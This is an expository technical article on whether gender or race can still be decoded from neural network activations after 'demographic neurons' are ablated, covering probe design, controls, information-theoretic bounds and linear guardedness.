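# Can gender or race still be read from a neural network after its "demographic neurons" are removed?

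## The claim that a few neurons carry gender or race

Neural networks that process faces or text often pick up information about people's gender and race, even when nobody trained them to. *SensitiveNets* (2019) describes an experiment with a version of ResNet-50, an image network, that had learned to tell whether two photographs show the same person. A small classifier added to the finished network could accurately sort faces by gender and by ethnicity using only 10% of the numbers that the network computed for each face.

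Researchers want to know where a network holds information about gender or race. If a handful of neurons carried gender, an engineer could switch them off in a system that ranks job applicants and leave the rest of the system alone. Several papers report such neurons, usually on the evidence that the network behaves differently once they are removed. This is limited evidence, because a network can change its behaviour and still contain the information. A stricter test is to train a new classifier on what remains and check whether it can still tell the groups apart.

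### Two things called a neuron

A network turns an image or a sentence into a list of numbers, then computes further lists from it in a series of steps called layers. The numbers are called activations. In a face recognition network, the final list for each photograph is called an embedding, and the network compares two faces by comparing their embeddings.

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, keeps a list of numbers for each token (a word or a piece of one). Each layer adds its results to the list rather than overwriting it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. The results come from two kinds of component: attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which works on one token at a time.

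"Neuron" can mean a hidden unit of an MLP block. The block expands its input into a much longer list of intermediate numbers, the hidden units, and each unit then adds something to the residual stream. Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, write the block's output as a sum:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_j a_j(x)\, v_j$$

Here x is the input, a_j(x) is the activation of unit j, and v_j is that unit's output vector, which is fixed after training. In many recent models, the activation is the product of two numbers computed from x. One holds the content, and the other is a gate that controls how much of it passes through. Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, has 8,192 of these units in each of its 16 layers, or 131,072 in total (Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López, 2026, *Fairness Pruning*).

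"Neuron" can also mean a single coordinate of an embedding. Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, study a Dutch version of the language model BERT whose final layer gives 768 numbers per token, and they treat "dimension 211" as one candidate for where gender might be encoded. *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification* (2020) treats a face network's output in the same way. A linear classifier using every unit got the labelled gender right 91.1% of the time, and 71.5% of the units differed between the two genders by more than chance would explain. But gender accounted for less than half a percent of the variation in an average unit and about 4% in the best one, so no single coordinate in that network looks much like a gender neuron.

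Removing a neuron does different things under the two meanings, so a finding about one kind of neuron does not transfer to the other without further argument. Ablating a neuron means replacing its activation with a fixed or uninformative value, such as zero or its average over many inputs. Setting hidden unit k to zero subtracts a_k(x)v_k from the residual stream. Because v_k generally has nonzero entries in many coordinates, this shifts each of them a little, but leaves everything written by attention and earlier layers in place. Setting coordinate i to zero erases everything written to that coordinate, whichever component wrote it, and leaves the other coordinates unchanged.

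### Probes, and the labels they predict

A probe is a classifier trained to predict an attribute from a network's activations. The network itself stays as it is, and only the probe learns. The most common kind is linear. It takes the list of activations h, multiplies each number by a weight, and adds up:

$$s(h) = w \cdot h + b$$

If the score s is positive, the probe predicts one group, and if it is negative, the other. With more than two groups, each group has its own set of weights, and the probe predicts the group with the highest score. The weights w also define the direction in activation space along which the score rises fastest, which is why researchers refer to a "gender direction" or a "race direction". Researchers like linear probes because they compute only a weighted sum. If that is enough to separate the groups, the network has presumably already done most of the processing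 needed to distinguish them.

However, a probe can only predict the labels it was trained on, and the labels "gender" and "race" mean different things in different datasets.

Gender labels for photographs usually record what an observer sees. In *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (2021), annotators chose between "predominantly feminine", "predominantly masculine" and "unknown". The scheme has no non-binary option, on the grounds that gender identity can't be labeled from an image and belongs only in studies where people can report their own. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), which automatically labels people in a large collection of web images, also records perceived gender as binary.

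In text, a gender or race label may apply to a word, a name, the person a sentence describes or the person who wrote it. Klein and colleagues use 60 pairs of gendered Dutch words. You, Nikeghbal and Diesner (2026), in *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models*, label whole sentences and add a third category for neutral wording such as singular "they", which is a property of the sentence more than of anyone in it. Researchers often infer a person's gender from their name. Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, follow earlier work in doing this with names such as "Mary", and acknowledge that it can be inaccurate. The degree of inaccuracy depends on the name. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) tested whether the Gemma-2 models assign names to the expected gender and found that errors were concentrated among names with ambiguous or less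 common gender markers, such as Jiao and Chiharu, for which the models often defaulted to female.

Race labels are coarser still. Hu and colleagues merge "Chinese" into "Asian" and "Mexican" into "Latino" in one dataset. In another, made up of clinical notes, they drop Native American patients because there are only three. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, took the race of Twitter users from a corpus in which a statistical method had estimated it from each author's location and choice of words. They treated tweets in African-American English as the work of Black authors and tweets in Standard American English as the work of white ones. They acknowledge that this is an extreme case, because the language itself reveals the label. Their gender labels came from users' names and photographs.

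A probe that is said to find race in a network has only predicted a label in a dataset. In some datasets that label is close to what a reader would mean by race, but in others it is closer to dialect.

### How researchers pick the neurons

A neuron set is the group of neurons identified by a search method as carrying gender or race. Three search methods are common for hidden units.

Gradient attribution raises a unit's activation in small steps from zero to its actual value and adds up how strongly the model's prediction responds at each step. Veloso and Schütze use this method, and *The Devil is in the Neurons* (2024) introduces a variant called Integrated Gap Gradients. Alignment with a probe, which Hu and colleagues use, looks for units whose output vectors v_j point in the same direction as a trained probe's direction w. The remaining method compares activations between prompts that differ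 in one demographic word. Martra and colleagues feed a model "A man approached the officer on the street" and the same sentence with "woman", and rank the units by the absolute change in their average activation.

These searches measure different things. A neuron may respond strongly to the word "woman" but hardly affect what the model writes next. The prompt comparison will rank that neuron high, but gradient attribution will not. Two methods may therefore select different neurons, and there is no obvious reason to treat either set as the real "demographic neurons".

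Each search also produces a ranking, and the researchers must choose a cutoff. Martra and colleagues remove between 1 and 40 units, while Veloso and Schütze remove the top 10 or the top 50. Hu and colleagues take the top 20 candidates from the last four MLP layers and keep those whose associated words clearly fit the group. Which neurons end up in the set therefore depends partly on the network and partly on these choices.

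### The usual argument and the stricter test

After identifying a set of neurons, researchers usually ablate it and observe how the model's behavior changes. Martra and colleagues state that if removing the neurons measurably disrupts the model's response to demographic attributes, "the localization is valid". You and colleagues likewise describe masking their gender neurons as "causal validation".

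This claim is partly right, because if the output changes when only these neurons are ablated, then they affect the output. The experiment should also check that removing an equally large random group does not have the same effect. But calling an attribute localised means that only the named neurons carry it, so that the rest of the layer does not reveal it, and a change in behaviour cannot establish this.

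Suppose two neurons in a layer both activate for female names, and later layers rely on the first. Ablating the first neuron changes the output, as the usual argument requires, but the second neuron's activation can still be used to tell female names from the rest. The experiment shows that the model uses the first neuron, but not how many others hold the same information.

In this toy case, a probe can show whether the names are still separable only if it is retrained after the ablation. A frozen probe, trained before the ablation and applied unchanged afterwards, may have put all its weight on the first neuron. If so, its accuracy will drop to chance, which shows only that its original way of separating the names no longer works. A refitted probe, trained on the new activations, will move its weight to the second neuron and separate the names as well as before.

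Elazar and Goldberg found this difference in 2018, in an experiment that did not involve neuron sets. They trained a text encoder on tweets together with an adversary, a second classifier trained to predict the author's race from the encoder's output, while the encoder was trained to make it fail. By the end, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, where guessing gives 50%. A new classifier of the same design, trained on the finished encoder's output, reached 56.0%, and 59.7% in a further run on tweets not used in the adversarial training. These figures are modest, and the adversarial training had removed some of the signal, since a classifier could reach 64.5% without it. But the adversary's failure to beat chance did not show that all the information about race was gone.

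Klein and colleagues apply the same idea to a neuron, here meaning a single coordinate. Dimension 211 was their best single predictor of gender, but a linear classifier retrained without it still scored above 92%. They conclude that the model spreads information about gender across many dimensions.

It is a natural conclusion, and people reach for it quickly. An attribute is distributed when many neurons each carry part of the signal; a related idea, superposition, is roughly that a network stores more features than it has neurons, so that features have to share them. But "the attribute survived, so it must be distributed or in superposition" leaves out several steps. Written in full, the argument looks like this:

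1. The ablation removed everything that the neuron set carried. Setting activations to zero or to a constant average does this for the neurons themselves. Other interventions may not: Hu and colleagues force activations to be strongly negative, and the size of the negative number still varies with the input, so a probe could in principle use it.

2. The refitted probe reads out what the network encoded and does not learn the task for itself. A probe trained on a short list of words might simply memorise which words are feminine. Klein and colleagues guard against this by never letting the same word appear in both the training and the test data.

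3. The search did not simply miss neurons. If a layer has 60 gender neurons and the search names 40, the attribute will survive the ablation although it sits in a small and quite definite place. Searches also have borders. Martra and colleagues leave attention out of theirs, and Hu and colleagues look at no MLP layer before the last four.

4. What survives is the attribute and not a proxy, meaning other content, such as a name, a language or an occupation, from which one can infer it. Some of the clinical notes that Hu and colleagues use never state the patient's race and mention, for instance, that the patient needed a Spanish interpreter. A probe could do well on such notes by detecting languages.

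5. Therefore the attribute is distributed or in superposition.

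## How to test what remains after an ablation

Refitting a probe costs very little, but several choices along the way can make the result misleading. The test runs as follows:

1. Record the network's activations for people or texts with known labels, and split the people or texts into three groups.
2. Choose the neuron set using only the first group.
3. Ablate the set, and rerun the rest of the network if the probe will read a later layer.
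4. Train a new probe on the ablated activations of the second group.
5. Score it on the third group, next to a probe trained and tested without the ablation.

The outcome is the residual decodability, meaning how far above chance a refitted probe still predicts the attribute after a removal.

Chance accuracy depends on how many groups there are and how common each one is. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a probe to pick out named entities, such as people and organisations, from BERT's activations. It was right 93.5% of the time, but always guessing the most common label would have scored 86.1%. Balanced accuracy corrects for unequal group sizes by averaging a classifier's accuracy in each group, so a constant guess scores 50% with two groups and 25% with four.

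All of one person's data has to go in either the training set or the test set. In *TEMPER*, a study of removing gender and ethnicity from face embeddings, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) point out that a person's gender label is the same in every photograph, so a classifier can label a new photograph by matching it to a labelled one of the same person. Engineers train face recognition networks to make that match easy. If the same person appears in both sets, the probe may be recognising that person rather than detecting gender. The same problem arises with tweets by one author and with repeated words.

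Another reason to choose the neurons on separate people is that a search over thousands of neurons will find some that distinguish the groups in its sample by chance. Ablating them removes these chance differences from that sample only, so the ablation looks more thorough there than it would on other people.

The probe's data should also be free of obvious correlations between the attribute and other content. Elazar and Goldberg trained some of their text encoders on a deliberately unbalanced set of tweets, in which men wrote 80% of the positive tweets and women wrote 80% of the negative ones. A probe trained on the same mix could score well on gender by detecting sentiment, so they trained and tested the probe on tweets in which gender and sentiment were unrelated.

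### What to put in the neuron's place

Researchers replace the neuron's value with zero, its average, or sometimes its value on another input, which they call resampling. Zero and the average are equivalent for a linear probe refitted on the ablated layer, because both replace neuron k with a constant c. This adds w_k c to every score, and training adjusts the intercept b to compensate.

A frozen probe keeps the intercept it learned before the ablation. Suppose a neuron's average activation is 3 and the probe gives it a weight of 2. Setting the neuron to zero lowers the probe's scores by 6 on average. If most scores were between −5 and 5, nearly all of them are now below zero, so the probe assigns nearly everyone to the same group. Its balanced accuracy drops to about 50%, even if the other neurons still rank the two groups correctly. Setting the neuron to its average instead avoids this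 shift.

The average that replaces a neuron's activation has to be taken over everyone, because using one average for women and another for men would put the gender label back into the data. Resampling carries the same risk if the replacement value comes from someone in the same group.

Many systems scale each face embedding to length 1. If someone then zeroes one coordinate, a nonlinear probe can work out that coordinate's original size, though not its sign, from how far the embedding's length falls below 1. Rescaling the embedding to length 1 afterwards removes this information.

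The replacement value matters more for the network's later computations. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) distinguish two kinds of damage: the network loses the neuron's information, and it receives activations unlike any in training. They ablated randomly chosen neurons inside attention, not MLP hidden units or embedding coordinates. Mistral 7B, a language model, normally predicts the next token correctly 60% of the time. With half of these neurons ablated, it scored 48% using zeros, 50% using averages, 51% using each neuron's most common value, and between 18% and 27% using resampled values. In an image model, however, the results for zeros, averages and most common values were statistically indistinguishable.

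A large behavioural effect after resampling may result mostly from disruption. This is less of a concern for a probe refitted at the ablated layer, although random values in the ablated neurons add noise to its training data.

### Where the probe reads

Suppose a neuron set consists of 20 of the 8,192 hidden units in one MLP block of Llama-3.2-1B. To test the claim that only those 20 carry gender in that layer, a researcher should probe the other 8,172. The block computes its hidden units in parallel, so ablating the 20 doesn't change the rest, and the researcher can simply drop their columns from the recorded activations.

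The residual stream just after the block still contains any gender information that earlier layers added, so a probe there can succeed even if those 20 units were the block's only gender units.

Later layers can also recompute the attribute. If a researcher ablates units at "shift" in "The nurse finished her shift", attention in later layers can still copy gender information from "her" to "shift". A high score at a later layer may therefore reflect recomputation rather than information that survived in the ablated layer.

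The probe and the ablation must also act on the same list of numbers. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) describes how this can go wrong in Mamba, a type of network that reads a sequence while updating a running state. The standard code returns a block's output in two parts, and anyone who stores only the part called the residual gets the residual stream from one block earlier, with no warning. The stored version differs from the right one by 31% in the middle of the network and by more than 90% at either end.

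### Frozen and refitted probes

Jiang's main experiment compares what a linear probe can read from a network before and after the direction it relies on is deleted. The experiment doesn't involve gender or race. The networks are small, and most have four layers and 128 numbers per position. Each learns to track one property of a sequence as it reads: in Parity, whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even; in S3, the current arrangement of three objects after a series of swaps and rotations; and in Dyck, how many brackets are still open. Because the right answer is known at every position, the probe can learn to predict it from the activations.

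Jiang then deletes the probe's direction:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

Here ŵ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1. The deletion removes the part of h that lies along ŵ, so the original probe then gives every input the same score. Setting one coordinate to zero is the special case in which ŵ points along that coordinate's axis.

Deleting the probe's direction barely changed the accuracy of a probe refitted afterward. For a transformer on Dyck, accuracy stayed at 1.000, and for Mamba on Parity it went from 0.987 to 0.988. Tasks with more than two answers give the probe several directions, and deleting all of them at once also had little effect on a refitted probe. In 58 of 60 training runs, a refitted probe stayed within 0.02 of its starting accuracy after one deletion.

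Jiang explains this with an example much like the two neurons for female names, but small enough to work by hand. Let y be +1 for one group and −1 for the other, and let the layer hold it twice:

$$h = (y,\, y)$$

Suppose a network stores a demographic label y twice, as h = (y, y). A probe with weights (1, 0) gives the score y and is always right. Deleting its direction leaves h′ = (0, y). The frozen probe now scores 0 for everyone, but a refitted probe with weights (0, 1) is always right. The network's behaviour collapses if later layers use the first coordinate and stays the same if they use only the second, but the label is still in h′ either way.

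The example depends on the probe using only one coordinate. A probe with equal weights would have the direction (1, 1)/√2, and deleting that direction leaves (0, 0), from which the attribute can't be recovered. Ablating a neuron can't have this effect because it removes one coordinate and leaves its copy intact. An attribute stored this way is redundant, meaning that any one of its several copies is enough to recover it.

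The trained networks showed both patterns. On Dyck, deleting the probe's direction reduced the models' task accuracy by close to a third, while a refitted probe lost no accuracy. On Parity and S3, the reported drop in task accuracy was between 0 and 4.9%. An appendix lists much larger drops on Parity, about 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, so the size of these behavioural effects is less settled than the probe result. Researchers usually take a large drop to mean that the network needed the information and a small one to mean that it did not, but neither conclusion follows if the information is still in the network after the deletion.

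Jiang then kept going: train a probe, delete its direction, train another, and so on, until a new probe did no better than chance or the deletions reached a limit. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The limit was 100 directions in the small networks and 256 in two larger pretrained ones, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. As a control, Jiang deleted equal numbers of random directions. Some of the results, averaged over four training runs each, were:

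| Task and network | Directions deleted | Refitted probe afterwards (chance) | Task accuracy lost | Lost with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, small Mamba-2 | 66 of 128 | 51.7% (50%) | 97% | 0% |
| Parity, small LSTM | 100 of 128 | 85.9% (50%) | 97% | 0% |
| Parity, Pythia-160M | 140 of 768 | 53.8% (50%) | 71% | 2% |
| Parity, Mamba-130M | 255 of 768 | 63.5% (50%) | 89% | 1% |
| Dyck, Pythia-160M | 256 of 768 | 42.0% (9.1%) | 92% | 42% |

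The losses are shares of the accuracy that each network had above chance. (Mamba-2 is a later version of Mamba, and an LSTM is an older kind of network that also keeps a running state.)

Jiang concludes that the networks did depend on the information. The random controls on Parity support this, because deleting random directions barely reduced performance, so the damage did not come simply from deleting many directions. The controls on Dyck give much weaker support, because deleting 256 random directions also reduced Pythia's performance by 42%.

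The weak point is the refitted probe's accuracy, which fell to chance before the limit in only 4 of 16 cases in the two pretrained networks. The small LSTM lost nearly all its ability to do Parity, but a refitted probe could still read the answer 86% of the time. Jiang's own objection to deleting one direction also applies to the LSTM. The information was still in the layer, so its failure at Parity can't show what would happen without that information.

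One small Mamba run on Parity gave the opposite result. After 23 deletions, a new probe scored 51.4%, about chance, but the network did the task as well as before. The deletions were at its last layer, which is followed only by a normalisation step and the output, so the answer was presumably still in the activations in a form the linear probe missed.

Experiments with demographic attributes show the same gap between an old classifier and a new one, though these experiments used training rather than ablation to suppress the attribute. Besides the race result already described, Elazar and Goldberg report three more cases in which the adversary trained alongside the encoder had close to 50% accuracy, but new classifiers reached 63.1% for race, 58.5% for gender and 57.3% for age. Öztürk and colleagues warn that the classifier used in training can be at chance on face embeddings while one trained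 afterwards can still predict the attribute.

### What the score proves

We can use information theory to define precisely what a probe's success or failure can establish. Let Z be the attribute and R the activations left after the ablation. The entropy H(Z) measures how uncertain Z is without knowing R. It is 1 bit for two equally common groups and 2 bits for four. The mutual information I(Z; R) measures how much knowing R reduces that uncertainty.

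Nobody can compute this directly for a real network, but a probe that outputs probabilities gives a bound. Its log loss on one person is −log₂ of the probability that it gave to the correct label. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, show that the expected log loss equals the uncertainty that truly remains, H(Z | R), plus a penalty for the probe's own errors. The penalty is never negative, so:

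$$I(Z;R) = H(Z) - H(Z\mid R) \;\ge\; H(Z) - \text{expected log loss}$$

Two equal groups have 1 bit of entropy, so a probe with a log loss of 0.6 bits shows that the activations hold at least 0.4 bits about the attribute. A log loss of 1 bit gives a lower bound of zero, and the activations could then hold anything from no information to the full bit. The bound can be negative if the probe is usually right but far too confident when it is wrong. Researchers estimate the loss from a finite test set, so the bound must exceed zero by more than sampling error could produce.

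If a probe predicts the attribute in new people better than chance, information about the attribute is present, but it may also be present when a probe does no better than chance.

Sometimes a probe fails only because it was trained badly. Jiang found that too strong a penalty on large weights cut one probe's accuracy from 97.8% to 41.8%. After an ablation, a drop like that would make it look as if the ablation had removed all the gender or race information.

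In other cases the information remains in a form that the probe can't use. Suppose a neuron stays near 0 for one group and is equally often +1 or −1 for the other. The averages are equal, so logistic regression, the usual linear probe, gives the neuron no weight. A probe that can square the activation will separate the groups perfectly.

Levy, Goldman and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Is Probing All You Need?*, found what looks like a real case. They took words that are not explicitly gendered but that BERT places near gendered ones, such as "captain" and "lipstick", and applied a method that removes linear information about gender. A linear probe fell from 99.95% to 48.7%. But words still tended to have neighbours with the same gender lean as before: the correlation between a word's original lean and that of its 100 nearest neighbours only fell from 0.638 to 0.601. A standard test of association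 with career and family words barely moved either. (The 99.95% is less impressive than it looks, since Levy and colleagues had assigned the labels by projecting the words onto a gender direction, which a linear probe can easily rediscover.)

This seems to favour the strongest probe available. Pimentel and colleagues argue for using it because a better probe gives a tighter bound. Öztürk and colleagues likewise train four families of classifier and report the best score.

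Some information about gender or race will almost always remain after an ablation, so checking only whether any remains tells us little. Processing can't add information about the input, but it can preserve all of it. Pimentel and colleagues point out that BERT almost certainly gives every sentence a different list of numbers, so in principle its activations contain all the information in the sentence. Deleting a few of those numbers would hardly change that. Öztürk and colleagues argue similarly that a face embedding that identifies a person can't be independent of that person's gender.

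It is more useful to ask how easily a probe can extract the attribute, and it makes sense to start with a linear probe because it can do so little by itself. If it succeeds, the attribute is present and easy to read, and a nonlinear probe adds little. If it fails, a stronger probe is needed before concluding that the attribute is gone. Jiang compared the two before any deletion, and the nonlinear probe scored at most 0.75 percentage points higher at the layers that mattered most, but about 6 points higher at one early layer.

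### Controls for the ablation

Comparing the ablation with ablations of random groups of equal size matters for probes as well as for behaviour. If a refitted probe's accuracy falls from 95% to 93% after the ablation, and ablating random groups from the same layer has the same effect, there is no reason to call the named neurons special.

Elazar and colleagues show how much a random control can change the interpretation of an ablation. Deleting 264 directions related to parts of speech reduced BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94.1% to 61.9%, while deleting 264 random directions reduced it only to 89.7%. For grammatical relations, they had to delete 738 of the 768 directions. Accuracy fell to 7.1%, compared with 12.3% for the random control, but so little of the layer remained that this comparison is almost uninformative.

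One random set of directions is not enough for comparison, because results can vary widely between draws. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) kept only a few random directions of a language model's activations and found that as few as three could match the full model or do far worse, depending on the draw. Jiang uses 500 random directions for some tests and counts how many do as much damage as the probe's own. With N random draws, the smallest possible p-value from this method is 1/(N + 1), so reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 draws.

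Random neurons may also be a weak control, because many of them hardly vary. Jiang therefore chose random directions along which the activations vary about as much as along the probe's direction. Removing these directions lowered the networks' accuracy by at most 0.4% of the amount above chance. The equivalent for neuron sets is to draw random neurons with similar variance to the named demographic neurons. Öztürk and colleagues also use random dimensions as a control in face embeddings.

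### Controls for the probe

A probe might also do well because it has learned the task for itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, test for this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label and training the same kind of probe to predict it. They call the gap between the probe's real accuracy and its accuracy on these random labels its selectivity. On parts of speech in ELMo, an older language model, their results were:

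| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good until one sees how much the nonlinear one can memorise.

This control only works if the same items appear in training and testing, because a probe can memorise random labels but can't predict them for words it hasn't seen. Hewitt and Liang note that this limits how well any probe can do on the control. A gender test that uses different people for training and testing already blocks this kind of memorising, so assigning each person a random label will put every probe at chance. Random labels are still useful for catching mistakes, because if a probe trained on them beats chance on new people, some data has probably leaked between the training and test sets.

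Researchers also disagree about what a high score on random labels means. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that probes a model through prompts and got 74.5% on random labels. That score would suggest the method is very unselective, but its other results pointed the opposite way. The paper questions the assumption that random labels measure only the probe, since the activations may encode what the task requires. To predict a word's random label, a probe must identify the word, and a language model's activations usually contain that information.

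Shuffling the real labels within categories is more useful for gender and race. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which intermediate states of a reasoning model would lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. Earlier states worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To rule this out, the experiment trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes did better than the controls in all 50 cases.

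The same method would work for occupations. If most nurses in a dataset are women, researchers could shuffle the gender labels among the nurses, then among the engineers, and so on. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can use only the link between gender and occupation. Any additional accuracy from a probe trained on the real labels comes from something else.

For text, a test also needs to account for how much the words reveal on their own. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT's activations with word vectors that ignore context. BERT gave a higher estimate of the information about parts of speech in only 5 of 11 languages. A probe trained on the raw words of a biography or a clinical note would provide a similar baseline for gender. If it predicts gender as well as the refitted probe does, the refitted probe's high score may reflect the text more than how the network stores gender.

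### When accuracy hides a difference

An ablation can make an attribute harder to read without lowering a probe's accuracy. For example, a probe trained before the ablation might reach 98% with a hundred examples, while one trained after it might need a hundred thousand to reach the same score.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the difference by asking how many bits it would take to send all the labels to someone who already has the activations. In the version that is easiest to run, the sender starts with a small block of labels and no model. Both sides train a probe on that block and use it to compress the next one, then retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until all the labels are through. The total is:

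$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

Here K is the number of possible labels, t₁ is the size of the first block, and p_θᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples. A probe that learns quickly compresses the later blocks well, so the total is small.

Voita and Titov reran Hewitt and Liang's comparison using description length. At ELMo's lowest layer, accuracy was higher for the random labels than for the real ones, 96.3% against 93.7%. Description length was also higher for the random labels, as expected, at 302,000 bits against 173,000. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) applies the same measure to demographic attributes in text. If a probe refitted after an ablation had the same accuracy but a much longer description length, the removed neurons had made the attribute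 easier to read but were not the only ones carrying it.

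## When deleting neurons defeats every linear probe

An ablation can remove all the information a linear probe could use, even if the probe is retrained afterward. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) shows that this condition, called linear guardedness, holds if and only if every group has the same average activation. With two groups, the difference between their means must be zero on every coordinate.

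### Why only the averages matter

A linear probe's score is a weighted sum of activations, so its average over a group depends only on the group's average activation. If women and men have the same average activation, every linear probe gives them the same average score. Individual scores can still differ, so the proof also has to show that these differences don't help a probe predict gender.

Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average activations of the two groups, and let the probe's score be s(h) = w·h + b. Take the case where μ₁ = μ₀ = μ. The average score in both groups is then c = w·μ + b. The losses that researchers use to train probes, such as log loss, are convex, which means that the average loss over several scores is never lower than the loss at their average. For each group z, this gives:

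$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{loss}(s(h), z)\mid z\big] \;\ge\; \text{loss}(c, z)$$

Replacing every score with c therefore can't increase the loss. Doing so turns the probe into a constant guess, so no linear probe beats the best constant guess.

For the other half of the proof, let the averages differ, with δ = μ₁ − μ₀. Under log loss, the best constant guess is a score b* that gives each person probability p of belonging to group 1, where p is that group's share of the population. Now tilt this guess slightly along the mean difference, with μ as the average over everyone:

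$$s_\varepsilon(h) = b^* + \varepsilon\,\delta\cdot(h-\mu)$$

Differentiating the expected log loss (in natural logarithms) at ε = 0 gives:

$$\frac{d}{d\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}[\text{log loss}] = -p(1-p)\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2$$

This is negative unless δ is zero, so if the averages differ at all, a linear probe with a small enough tilt does better than the constant guess.

Belrose and colleagues prove the result for any number of groups, and they show that it is equivalent to every neuron having zero covariance with every label. This means that the condition can be checked one neuron at a time. If no single neuron has a gap between its group averages, a linear probe gains nothing by combining a thousand of them. (A nonlinear probe might, for example by checking whether two neurons have the same sign.)

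### Where equal averages are not enough

The theorem is about loss, and accuracy can behave differently. For example, a neuron could be 0 for every man, 1 for 90% of women and −9 for the other 10%. Both groups average 0, so a probe trained with log loss will give everyone the same score. Yet a threshold at 0.5 classifies every man and 90% of women correctly, for a balanced accuracy of 95%. Training with log loss doesn't produce that threshold because the women at −9 would get confidently wrong predictions. A support vector machine, another common linear classifier, has the same limitation because its loss is also convex.

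Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) warn about this problem in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. A few outliers can pull a group's average away from most of its members. They propose a kind of median that resists outliers, but it takes a lot of computation with hundreds of neurons. In practice, they recommend the mean because it worked well on word vectors. A histogram of the activations would show a case as extreme as the one above.

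Equal averages in one sample also don't guarantee equal averages in another. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that after someone edits the activations to equalise the averages, a probe trained and tested on the same data will be at chance by construction. That result provides no evidence about new people.

Finally, a linear classifier with more than two outputs can recover the attribute. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, describe four clusters at the corners of a square, with one group at two opposite corners and the other group at the other two. Both groups have their average at the centre, so linear guardedness can hold. But a linear classifier with four outputs can identify the corner, and therefore the group. A language model's last layer is a linear classifier over thousands of tokens, so the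 model's choice of token can still depend on gender even if the activations entering that layer satisfy the theorem.

### What an ablation has to delete

Let S be the neuron set. Ablating it replaces those coordinates with constants and leaves the others alone, so the new mean difference is:

$$\delta'_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if neuron } i \text{ is in } S\\ \delta_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

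By the theorem, ablating S defeats every linear probe at that layer only if the neurons outside S had no gap before the ablation. If even one neuron outside S has a small gap, the ablation fails the criterion, however strongly the neurons inside S respond to gender.

This criterion is very hard to meet for the face recognition embeddings described earlier, where nearly three quarters of the coordinates differed reliably between the labelled genders. If those are differences in average activation, any neuron set that met the criterion would have to include all of those coordinates.

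For hidden units of an MLP block, the same criterion applies to a probe that reads the hidden units themselves. A probe on the residual stream needs a separate calculation. Let Δ₀ be the mean difference that the embeddings, attention and earlier layers have already put into the stream, and let g_j be the group gap of hidden unit j. Each unit adds a_j(x)v_j, so it contributes its gap times its output vector. After the block, the mean difference is:

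$$\Delta = \Delta_0 + \sum_j g_j v_j$$

Zeroing the units in S removes their terms from the sum:

$$\Delta' = \Delta_0 + \sum_{j \notin S} g_j v_j$$

Deleting all 8,192 hidden units in a block of Llama-3.2-1B would leave Δ₀ unchanged. If the token is "she", a probe may be able to read gender from the embedding alone. A linear probe can fail here only if Δ₀ and the contributions of the remaining units cancel exactly, which would be a coincidence if Δ₀ is not zero.

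Deleting gender units can even make gender easier to read. Suppose earlier layers have produced a mean difference of 3 between genders along some direction, and the block's gender units contribute −1 along it, for a total of 2. Deleting those units restores the difference to 3, so a linear probe will do better than before unless the deletion also adds noise. The deletion could still change the model's output a great deal, so the units could pass the usual behavioural test.

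### A layer of 1,000 neurons

We can use the criterion to determine when a probe fails completely, but not how well it does otherwise. We can calculate that for an artificial layer whose inputs come from two equally common groups. Within each group, the neurons' activations are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. Neuron i's average activation differs by g_i between the groups.

The best linear probe weights each neuron by its gap. The groups' average scores then differ by the sum of the squared gaps, which we can call D²:

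$$D^2 = \sum_i g_i^2$$

Within each group, the score's variance is also D², so its standard deviation is D. The best threshold lies halfway between the two averages, at a distance of D²/2 from each, or D/2 standard deviations. The probe's accuracy is therefore:

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi(D/2)$$

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

Now let 50 of the 1,000 neurons have a gap of 0.3 and the other 950 a gap of 0.1. On its own, a strong neuron predicts the group correctly 56.0% of the time and a weak one 52.0%. These gaps are small but realistic. Group membership explains about 2% of a strong neuron's variance and 0.25% of a weak neuron's, in line with the face recognition embeddings.

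| What the probe can read | D² | Best linear accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 neurons | 14 | 96.9% |
| Only the 50 strong neurons | 4.5 | 85.6% |
| Only 50 weak neurons | 0.5 | 63.8% |
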